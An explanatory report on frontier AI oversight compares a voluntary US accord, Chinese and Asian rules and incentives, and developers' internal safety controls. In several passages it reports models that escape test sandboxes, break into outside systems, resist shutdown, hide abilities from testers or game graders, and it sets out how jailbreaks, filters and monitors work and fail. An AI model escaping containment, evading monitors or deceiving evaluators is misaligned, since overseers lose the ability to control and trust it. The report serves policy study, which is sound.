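The first layer is internal controls. During training and after deployment, a company monitors what its models can do, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and whether they are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend. It must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives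 reports from the other three layers and must ensure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

If a model under test escaped its sealed environment, as Claude did, a monitor in the first layer should detect the connection and cut it. The internal team would stage a few escapes to test the alarm, and the auditor would repeat some of those trials or examine the records. If the alarm failed, the board committee would ask who was repairing it and, if the repair was late, ask why at its next meeting. Banks have organised risk control in a similar way for years.

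Its main limit is that the company decides what the controls are intended to do, and the internal team and the auditor both assess whether they are "operating as intended". Wheeler's objection that companies define the scope of their own oversight therefore applies here too.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three layers misses one problem in ten. If they miss problems independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if one problem in twenty is of a kind the company never built a control for, the second and third layers have nothing to check in those cases, and about 50 in a thousand get through. Adding a second auditor would not help unless someone asked what the company had failed to think of. An auditor may well ask that, but the accord's wording does not require it.

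The fourth layer depends on how independent a board committee can be. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors there who want to delay a model owe their seats to the person they may have to overrule. Still, a written warning makes it harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing, which may be the layer's most practical benefit.

### "Morally binding"

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

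Duball reports that Trump justified leaving supervision to companies by saying the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. This argument, that companies know their models better than outsiders do, is hard to reconcile with the document he had just signed, whose third layer requires an outsider to assess the controls on these models. If a paid auditor can do that, a well-funded government office presumably could too.

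Trump also expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who use AI for harm. Duball observes that he did not list the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is notable because the commission can take action against companies that deceive the public, and has done so when firms broke their published privacy promises. If a signatory falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, that would be a fairly clear case of deception, which general law could perhaps punish. But general law could not punish a signatory for setting itself weak standards and meeting them.

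Supporters fairly reply that a first agreement doesn't have to be complete. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not "the only thing we will ever do". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Until they agree on these, the accord is closer to six separate promises of self-regulation than to industry self-discipline, since each company writes its own controls and none has to meet a shared test.

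### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. The administration assigned follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, so the commission may be more involved than Trump's list suggested.

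On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, appears in xAI's place. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

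These deadlines are short, and a company that misses one will do so in public. That gives the accord some of the pressure it lacked in September. A reporter can ask on 1 January who the auditor is, and a company will find it hard to answer vaguely.

The order of the steps is less reassuring. The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first there may be little to audit against. The early start could be useful if the auditor is allowed to comment on the draft standards, but doing so would make it harder for the auditor to criticise them later. The board committee's target date is the same day the standards are due, so if it meets on schedule, it could be reviewing compliance with rules only a few days old, probably without an auditor's report.

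Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and the audit could then take three months or three years. The roadmap has a due date, but each company chooses the dates inside it, including when the technical controls will work. The White House set no date for publishing an auditor's findings, and under the accord's four layers those findings go to the board, not to the government or the public. The companies' shared standards have no date either.

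### The two texts compared

Four of the companies that signed in July 2023 signed again in 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia, which had joined in September 2023, also signed again, and xAI signed for the first time. Amazon and Microsoft, which develop their own models and also sell other companies' models to many businesses, signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord, with the December dates |
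|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later sixteen | Six companies |
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023 | "Frontier models" |
| Timing of checks | Mainly before a major release | During training and deployment |
| Role of outsiders | Experts attack the model; anyone can report flaws | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Public reporting | A report on each major new model | A roadmap for technical controls |
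| Theft of model weights | A promise to invest in protection | No specific promise |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Intended duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | No end stated; a law may follow |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord is more specific than the 2023 text about who is responsible. In 2023 a company promised that certain work would happen, but outsiders could not tell whom to ask whether it had. The accord assigns the work to an identifiable team, an auditor and a committee of directors. It also extends checks to training, which matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the escapes from test environments showed. And it directly addresses models that break into systems on their own initiative, whereas the 2023 text was mostly about what people might do with a model.

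In other ways, the companies promised less the second time. The accord has no equivalent of the 2023 promises to publish a report with each major model, pay outsiders for finding flaws, or share information about risks with governments, although the task force has since asked for incident reports. On paper, the earlier promises still apply to companies that signed both texts, because they were meant to last until regulation arrived and Congress has passed nothing that covers the same issues. A company might argue that California's law or the European Union's is close enough. Officials in 2026 could have removed some of the doubt by asking companies to renew the old promises by name, though that would not have shown how well companies had kept them.

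Of the five functions of supervision, both texts cover testing, and the accord adds a good deal on monitoring. But each company still sets its own standard, and neither text requires it to hold back a model, however bad the results. The only sanctions are embarrassment and the possibility of a law. In 2023 the companies treated such a law as the expected next step. Under the accord, according to Mascellino, it "may eventually make sense" to turn the measures into law. The day after the signing, there was little sign that anyone in Congress was ready to do so. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the pace of the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in the House's own AI task force report, and that consensus was "elusive".

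## What incentives do China and other countries offer in place of binding rules?

Voluntary pledges cost governments almost nothing and give companies little except goodwill and a chance of avoiding a law. China and several other countries have added tangible rewards, such as money, customers and lighter rules. China also has more binding AI law than its reputation for promoting industry suggests, though little of it deals with the most dangerous models.

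### Kinds of incentive

A subsidy pays part of the cost of building or installing AI, and officials can make it conditional on a safety test. They can attach the same condition to cheap computing power, which gives them influence for longer because a company needs computing power every month and could lose the discount if it skips a later test. Neither incentive improves safety if the only condition is that the company uses AI.

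In a regulatory sandbox, officials relax some rules and let a company try a product on a limited scale and for a limited time while they watch the results. The company reaches customers sooner, and the officials get operating data, which regulators of a new technology usually lack. They can also stop the trial before a fault spreads.

Governments are also large customers. A city that buys only tested systems gives its suppliers a commercial reason to have their systems tested. Official recognition, such as a certificate or a place on a recommended list, can give suppliers the same reason when they sell to private buyers who can't test products themselves. How well both incentives work depends on the quality of the test.

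A grace period postpones penalties after a law takes effect so that companies have time to prepare. Careless companies get the same delay as careful ones, so it is a poor reward for good conduct. Reduced penalties reward good conduct more directly, since a regulator can cut the fine for a company that reported and fixed its own fault. But both incentives work only alongside binding rules, because there must be a penalty to postpone or reduce.

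### "Inclusive and prudent" supervision

Chinese officials call their general approach to new industries "inclusive and prudent" supervision. National regulations on the business environment, in force since January 2020, require officials to leave new technologies enough room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. Officials may neither simply ban a new technology nor leave it unsupervised.

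Inclusiveness mostly means that a company can start without special permission and gets a warning for a small breach. Prudence means that officials step in when the harm could be serious. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) combines an inclusive attitude to research and use with timely action against threats to national security, the public interest or people's rights. It is a guidance document from the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. This approach is close to Braithwaite's idea of starting with persuasion and keeping sanctions in reserve. It also gives officials a lot of discretion, because neither term specifies how serious a risk must be before they intervene.

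### Shanghai and Shenzhen

Two of China's richest cities wrote this approach into local law in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Most of Shanghai Municipality's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) aims to promote growth. The city offers "compute awards", special funds, possible discounts on loan interest, and help with housing and schools for scarce specialists. State bodies and state-owned companies must take the lead in using the AI applications on an official list. Public buyers can, with approval, purchase innovative products without an open tender.

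These purchasing rules could be a strong safety incentive, since the regulations require public bodies to buy "safe and reliable" products. But the regulations don't define that phrase or tie the compute awards to a test result. Shanghai encourages companies to have their models tested and, where the public interest is at stake, to submit the reports to the city. It also has a "Shanghai Standard" mark, which a third party must approve. The mark goes on the text of a technical standard, so a buyer can't use it to check whether a particular camera or robot meets that standard.

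Riskier products are supervised more closely. High-risk products go on a list and need a compliance review. For low- and medium-risk products, companies disclose information in advance and officials deal with problems afterwards. City departments can also list minor violations that carry no administrative penalty, and respond to them with criticism, education or an official talk. This is a simple form of reduced penalty, but a company receives it because the offence is minor, whether or not it tried to find and fix the problem.

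Shenzhen Municipality's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) set up similar risk levels. Article 44 lets a company pilot a low-risk product that has no national or local standard yet if the product meets international standards or norms for advanced products, except in fields involving national security, public interests or personal safety. A camera that checks the paint on toy cars would probably qualify, but one that checks brake castings probably would not, because a missed crack can kill someone. The exception sensibly limits these pilots to products whose mistakes do little harm, but somebody has to classify each product first, and both cities left the detailed rules on risk levels to later documents.

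Shenzhen's regulations also contain duties, which on paper amount to co-regulation. Anyone who develops or applies AI must review its ethical safety and assess its risks, and must not supply products that harm health or endanger the public. Offenders can face penalties under other laws.

### AI Plus

China's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through the whole economy, including factories, hospitals and public services. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it more a "policy meme" than a plan, a rallying cry that helped officials and companies mobilise resources. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, responded to the programme with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

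The following month, China's cabinet, the State Council, made the programme more definite by setting national targets for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The same document calls for safer AI but sets no comparable numerical target for it.

This imbalance could matter a great deal in factories. Local officials compete to show that they are meeting national priorities, and Carnegie found state-owned companies and local governments rushing to adopt models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek despite heavy debts. Officials can easily report how many plants have installed inspection cameras, but finding out how many cracks the cameras missed is much harder and does not help anyone get promoted.

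### What Chinese law requires

Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public face several binding rules, mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

| Instrument | In effect from | Legal force | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Binding | Register certain algorithms; let users turn off personalisation |
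| Rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes) | January 2023 | Binding | Label synthetic media; verify users' identity |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Assess and file services that could influence public opinion |
| Measures on labelling AI content | September 2025 | Binding | Add visible labels and hidden metadata |
| Basic safety requirements, GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | Recommended standard | Check training data and the model's answers |
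| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; third version September 2026 | Guidance | Identify and manage a wide range of risks |
| Ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications | May 2026 | Guidance | Keep human control at key stages |

To file a generative AI service, a company submits information about it along with its own safety assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can delay the public launch. According to Carnegie, companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

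The line between binding and recommended is less clear than the table suggests. The "T" in the number of the national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), marks it as recommended, but a company that wants the CAC to accept its filing still has good reason to follow it. Under an earlier version of the requirements, from February 2024, a company had to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers had to be acceptable.

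A 90 per cent pass mark may be tolerable for a chatbot that sometimes says something offensive or politically awkward, but it would be useless against catastrophic misuse. A model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon in one in twenty attempts would still pass.

The generative AI measures also apply only to services for the public in China. They don't cover a developer that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally, or a factory that runs a generative model only on its own production line, although ordinary laws on product quality and workplace safety still apply. None of the binding AI measures in the table sets a capability threshold for frontier models or requires developers to test whether a model could escape human control, and those risks are covered mainly in the guidance.

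### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's first framework, in 2024, already mentioned the extreme risk of AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Under the framework, the government would grade systems by risk and register those above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. Industry associations would write self-discipline agreements stricter than the law. Service providers would report safety incidents promptly to the authorities, and the public would have a way to complain.

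The proposal to register systems by capacity could be an important change if it became law. Filing now depends on whether a service can influence the public, so it can miss a dangerous model that only a few people use.

The second version followed in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual", with more than 30 measures for different stages of a product's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and deployers should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before connecting them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists new principles for grading risks among the main changes. The roles changed less, since the first version had already called for complaint channels and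 stronger industry self-discipline, which Geopolitechs presents as advances in the second.

A separate analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that the second version is not binding, but suggests it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. This gives companies good reason to read it closely, but less reason to follow the expensive parts before a regulator asks.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, with guidance from the CAC and help from research institutes and companies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control a separate principle. It describes models that kept working after an instruction to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. It also encourages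 sandboxes that allow for mistakes.

Companies carry the main responsibility under the new version, alongside government supervision, industry self-discipline and public scrutiny. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher who helped to explain the new version to state media described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Some of the tests companies need are not ready yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in the same report that routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails still had to be developed.

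The government is building some of those tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The Straits Times (2026) reports, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that policymakers have also been preparing for some of the extreme risks that worry American researchers. For now, most published measures on those risks are advice. In May 2026 TC260 added guidelines on AI ethics and safety that call for human control and emergency intervention, but *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that they are officially a "principle-based and reference technical document". Chinese companies have also made a joint safety pledge through an industry alliance.

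### Loose and strict periods

Carnegie's history of Chinese AI policy since 2017 fits poorly with the idea that rules will tighten as the technology matures and evidence of harm accumulates. People imply this idea when they defend light rules as suitable for an early stage, though the history is only a rough test of it.

From 2017 to early 2020, China spent heavily on AI and regulated it very little. It then became stricter. The authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, China loosened its approach again to help its companies catch up, and it put off plans for a comprehensive AI law. Since early 2025 the signals have been mixed, with DeepSeek's success encouraging more control and a weak economy discouraging it.

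The timing of China's generative AI measures gives only weak support to the argument that the early stage began again in 2022 because the technology was new. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, was very strict and required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars objected in public, companies including Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version in July was considerably softer. In those three months officials had learned what the draft would cost, but they can't have learned much about the harms of chatbots.

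Carnegie's own explanation is that China tightens control when its leaders feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when they feel behind. This fits the dates better. But there are only four periods, and perceived technological strength and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, so the history can't show which mattered more.

The idea of a sequence still has some merit, because the ability to regulate seems to accumulate even when the will to use it varies. The CAC created its algorithm registry in the strict period, kept it through the loose one, and adapted it for generative AI. Its staff also learned what information to ask for and what companies could realistically do.

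China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tougher enforcement by regulators, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) covers a report that found a similar shift in generative AI policy, from technological development alone towards practical use and comprehensive regulation. China still had no single national AI law in early November, when the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, held a press conference on its plans. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), China will now speed up work on one. Probably the biggest open question in Chinese AI policy is whether that law will cover frontier models or mostly gather existing rules on content and data.

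### Japan and South Korea

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI in May 2025, which took full effect that September. It requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures but sets no fine for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies guidance. Japanese companies have long tended to follow official guidance, so the lack of a fine may matter less than it would elsewhere. The law would be poorly suited to dealing with a foreign developer that refused to cooperate.

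South Korea has binding rules, but as of early December 2026 it is not yet fining companies that break them. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The Act requires companies to tell users about certain uses of AI and to manage the risks of systems in sensitive fields and of the very largest models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars.

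The grace period makes sense for a small company that has to work out whether the law covers its product. It hardly matters for a frontier developer, because a $20,000 fine is negligible to a company that spends billions of dollars a year. If such a company complies, it will be to protect its reputation or its relations with the ministry.

### India and Singapore

India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 and decided against a separate AI law for the time being. The guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and they recommend a national database of AI incidents. They are not binding, but India has since made the labelling of synthetic content compulsory for online platforms. The ministry behind the guidelines also subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers. The ministry could fill the database much faster if it gave subsidised computing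 power only to companies that agreed to report their incidents.

Singapore has concentrated on making tests easier to run. In 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that lets a company check its own system against a set of principles and show customers the report. Taking part is voluntary, and a good report does not guarantee that a system is safe.

A 2025 pilot went further by pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined finished applications in their real settings, which helps close the gap between developers' and deployers' own checks. Singapore then turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox. Companies still choose whether to enter, so those with the most to hide will presumably stay out.

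### The United Kingdom

Britain's main voluntary arrangement lets its AI Security Institute test models before release if the developer agrees. In return, the developer gets skilled testers and some public credibility. *Guardrails for growth*, a report that the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, praises the institute's work but explains that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about incidents. It also doesn't ensure that anyone acts when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

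The disagreement is the hardest of these problems to solve with incentives. A company may welcome testers who find a bug it can fix in a week, but if the testers conclude that it should cancel the launch, public recognition is unlikely to make up for the lost sales. The committee wants the government to have the power to stop deployment. It also wants compulsory incident reporting and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

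Prime Minister Andy Burnham prefers to seek agreement on international principles before introducing a British AI bill, and the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are not an Act of Parliament. There is a reasonable case for this order, since the committee notes that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. But Britain could still set conditions for selling those models to British customers, as the European Union does under its AI Act, and it could require incident reports without a worldwide agreement.

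### Evidence that incentives change conduct

Binding rules produced the clearest changes in company behaviour. Carnegie credits the Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms with pushing platforms to let users turn personalisation off. A vaguer duty in the same rules, to spread "positive energy", was impossible to enforce. Carnegie also describes CAC teams auditing how models answer politically sensitive questions, and a regulator increasingly confident that it can control those answers. Companies can evidently change how their models behave when a launch depends on it. These changes mostly concerned content and provide little evidence about accidents or weapons.

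Most of the evidence on incentives concerns how much money companies raised. China's share of worldwide equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, the year of its national AI plan, though private investors were enthusiastic about AI anyway. Economists found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the sandbox run by Britain's financial regulator. Neither result shows that companies became more careful. Singapore's pilot produced safety tests, some of which might not have happened otherwise, but it had no comparison group. No published study appears to compare accidents or test results at companies that received an AI incentive with those at similar companies that did not.

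Counting certificates or grants is a poor way to measure what an incentive achieves, because the companies that apply are often the ones that were already careful. Take a hypothetical city where 40 of 100 parts makers already test their cameras properly. The city offers 100,000 yuan to any parts maker that passes a test, and 50 collect the money, including those 40. Officials can report 50 safe parts makers at a cost of 5 million yuan, but the grant changed the conduct of only ten, at 500,000 yuan each. The 50 that never applied are as risky as before.

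A city could measure the true effect fairly cheaply. If more plants applied than it could fund, it could choose among them by lottery. A year later, it could send the same batch of cracked castings to the winners and the losers and count how many each group missed.

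## What controls do AI developers run on their own models?

Most of the checking of a frontier model happens inside the company that builds it, whatever governments ask for. Many of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

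The best-known frameworks belong to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

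OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example to follow from training to use. OpenAI delayed parts of the work for safety reasons, released the model on 3 September 2026, and published several accounts of what it had done.

### Choosing which dangers count

A risk assessment starts with threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI system could contribute to a disaster, and the company chooses which ones to use. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Anthropic's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that held up Astra, but it tests its models for hacking ability and restricts it.

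Each company sets a capability threshold for each danger, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google define this threshold differently for biological weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and use it. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats. Google's threshold, in wording adopted in September 2025, is help for people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

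Anthropic's and Google's wordings sound alike but could give different answers about the same model. Google's concerns expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack. If a model raised the chance of a successful attack from 1 to 2 per cent for each of 100 groups, and each successful attack would kill 1,000 people, it would add 1,000 expected deaths. Someone applying Anthropic's wording might reasonably say that one percentage point is not significant help to any single group. Google, however, cannot find out from laboratory tests whether there are 100 such groups or two.

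A developer's estimate of the risk a new model adds also depends on the baseline. Once several models can explain how to make a pathogen, a new one adds almost nothing to what a novice could already get, so every developer could truthfully report adding little risk while the total danger grew. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A model crosses that threshold if it lets a well-funded team create a new weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to.

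The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. Anthropic plans to maintain at least its current protections against biological misuse, and recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its model will not make such attacks significantly more likely. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now argues that a company pausing alone could put the least careful developers in the lead. Google added a lower tier in April, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "tracked capability levels", to monitor some abilities before they become critical.

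Anyone can read these thresholds, which is an advantage over the unpublished White House framework. It is harder to check how the company applies them, because the company decides what "significant" and "meaningful" mean in each case.

### Training and internal use

A model can do harm long before customers get it, because developers first give it to their own staff, often as a coding agent with access to valuable systems. Anthropic worries that such a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether it is safe.

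OpenAI tightened its controls on training during Astra's development. In a separate incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, while the company isolated its training systems from outside networks and expanded monitoring. Larger runs for future versions stayed on hold longer, and the biggest resumed on 28 August.

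Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before OpenAI staff could use it internally, and at first only some of them had access. Automated monitors read the model's actions and written reasoning in all work where it used tools. If they found something suspicious, they alerted a person who could stop the job. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused any internal work that did not yet meet these rules.

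OpenAI's own managers made these decisions, and the public learned of them only when the company chose to write about them. Anthropic's rules require it to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. A deadline is better than leaving the timing open, but the 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, not when staff begin using the model.

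Internal use matters most if AI takes over AI research, and Anthropic has tried to define when that would happen. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve would also meet the threshold, if automation was a plausible cause. Suppose more computing power and better methods are together worth a ninefold increase in scale in a normal year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so the increase would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply, and has revised it twice since February.

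In late September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The idea comes from aviation and nuclear power, where an operator has to make a full, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. OpenAI concedes that an argument about AI can't yet be as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

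### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and experts.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of a well-protected operating system. These results are convincing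 evidence of the model's ability because the attacks worked.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. Suppose a developer gives 30 novices a model and a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon, and none of them succeeds. The true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, because at that rate all 30 would fail in about one trial in twenty. A larger trial would reduce this uncertainty, but someone outside the company might still use the model more skilfully than its testers did.

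Companies therefore increasingly act before they have proof that a model has dangerous capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had them. Earlier, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence, and turned on the matching safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

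This kind of caution is sensible when a wrong guess could kill many people. It also means that once a company can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, the focus should shift to whether the safeguards are good enough, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. The Astra card has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI distinguishes cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Evaluators can't tell from a good score alone whether a model behaved well out of habit or because it suspected a test.

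OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident and added a tempting target, such as the security system around the test, to see whether a model would attack it instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of runs. Astra never did, which is one of its best results. But on 9 September OpenAI revised the card to explain how these tests related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

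### Safety training and filters

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then measure how often attempts to get around these refusals, called jailbreaks, succeed. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of tests, OpenAI wrote half the prompts with an attacking program that it had kept out of training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely memorised the attacks.

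The remaining 8.5 per cent matters because people can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. Real-world rates will differ because attempts are not independent and OpenAI chose hard prompts. Still, the effect of repeated attempts explains why OpenAI also tests how well the model holds up as their number grows, and why developers do not rely on refusals alone.

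Filters, usually called classifiers, are separate AI models that check a user's request and the answer for dangerous content. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan with four layers. Access rules determine who can use which version, and fast filters check each conversation as it happens. Slower monitors examine conversations afterwards, using a model that needs little compute to pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff retrain the filters when new jailbreaks are discovered. A careless misuser has to get past all four layers, but the layers may miss the same misuse because the same company built them.

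Filters also block legitimate users. Suppose one biology conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those but blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 10 million conversations, it would catch 95 malicious ones and block about 100,000 harmless ones. Most of the people wrongly blocked would be students, doctors and researchers, and some would move to a competitor with weaker filters.

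Anthropic had to make this trade-off in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could help someone make a weapon. If the whole reduction fell on harmless conversations in the example, the number blocked would drop to about 15,000. Finding out whether the change also let through a larger number of dangerous conversations requires data that Anthropic holds.

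Outsiders can test filters more easily than most other controls, because they can use the product. OpenAI hires external red-teamers and worked with Gray Swan, a security company, on attacks hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic pays people who find jailbreaks, and it aims for its internal testers to eventually find more jailbreaks than all of them combined.

### Security of the weights

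A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters, so weak security can undo the other safeguards.

Under Anthropic's published plan, more than one person must approve access to model weights, access is temporary, and employees must confirm their identity with a physical device. The plan also includes fake weights that trigger an alarm if anyone accesses them. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra and restricted who could open them.

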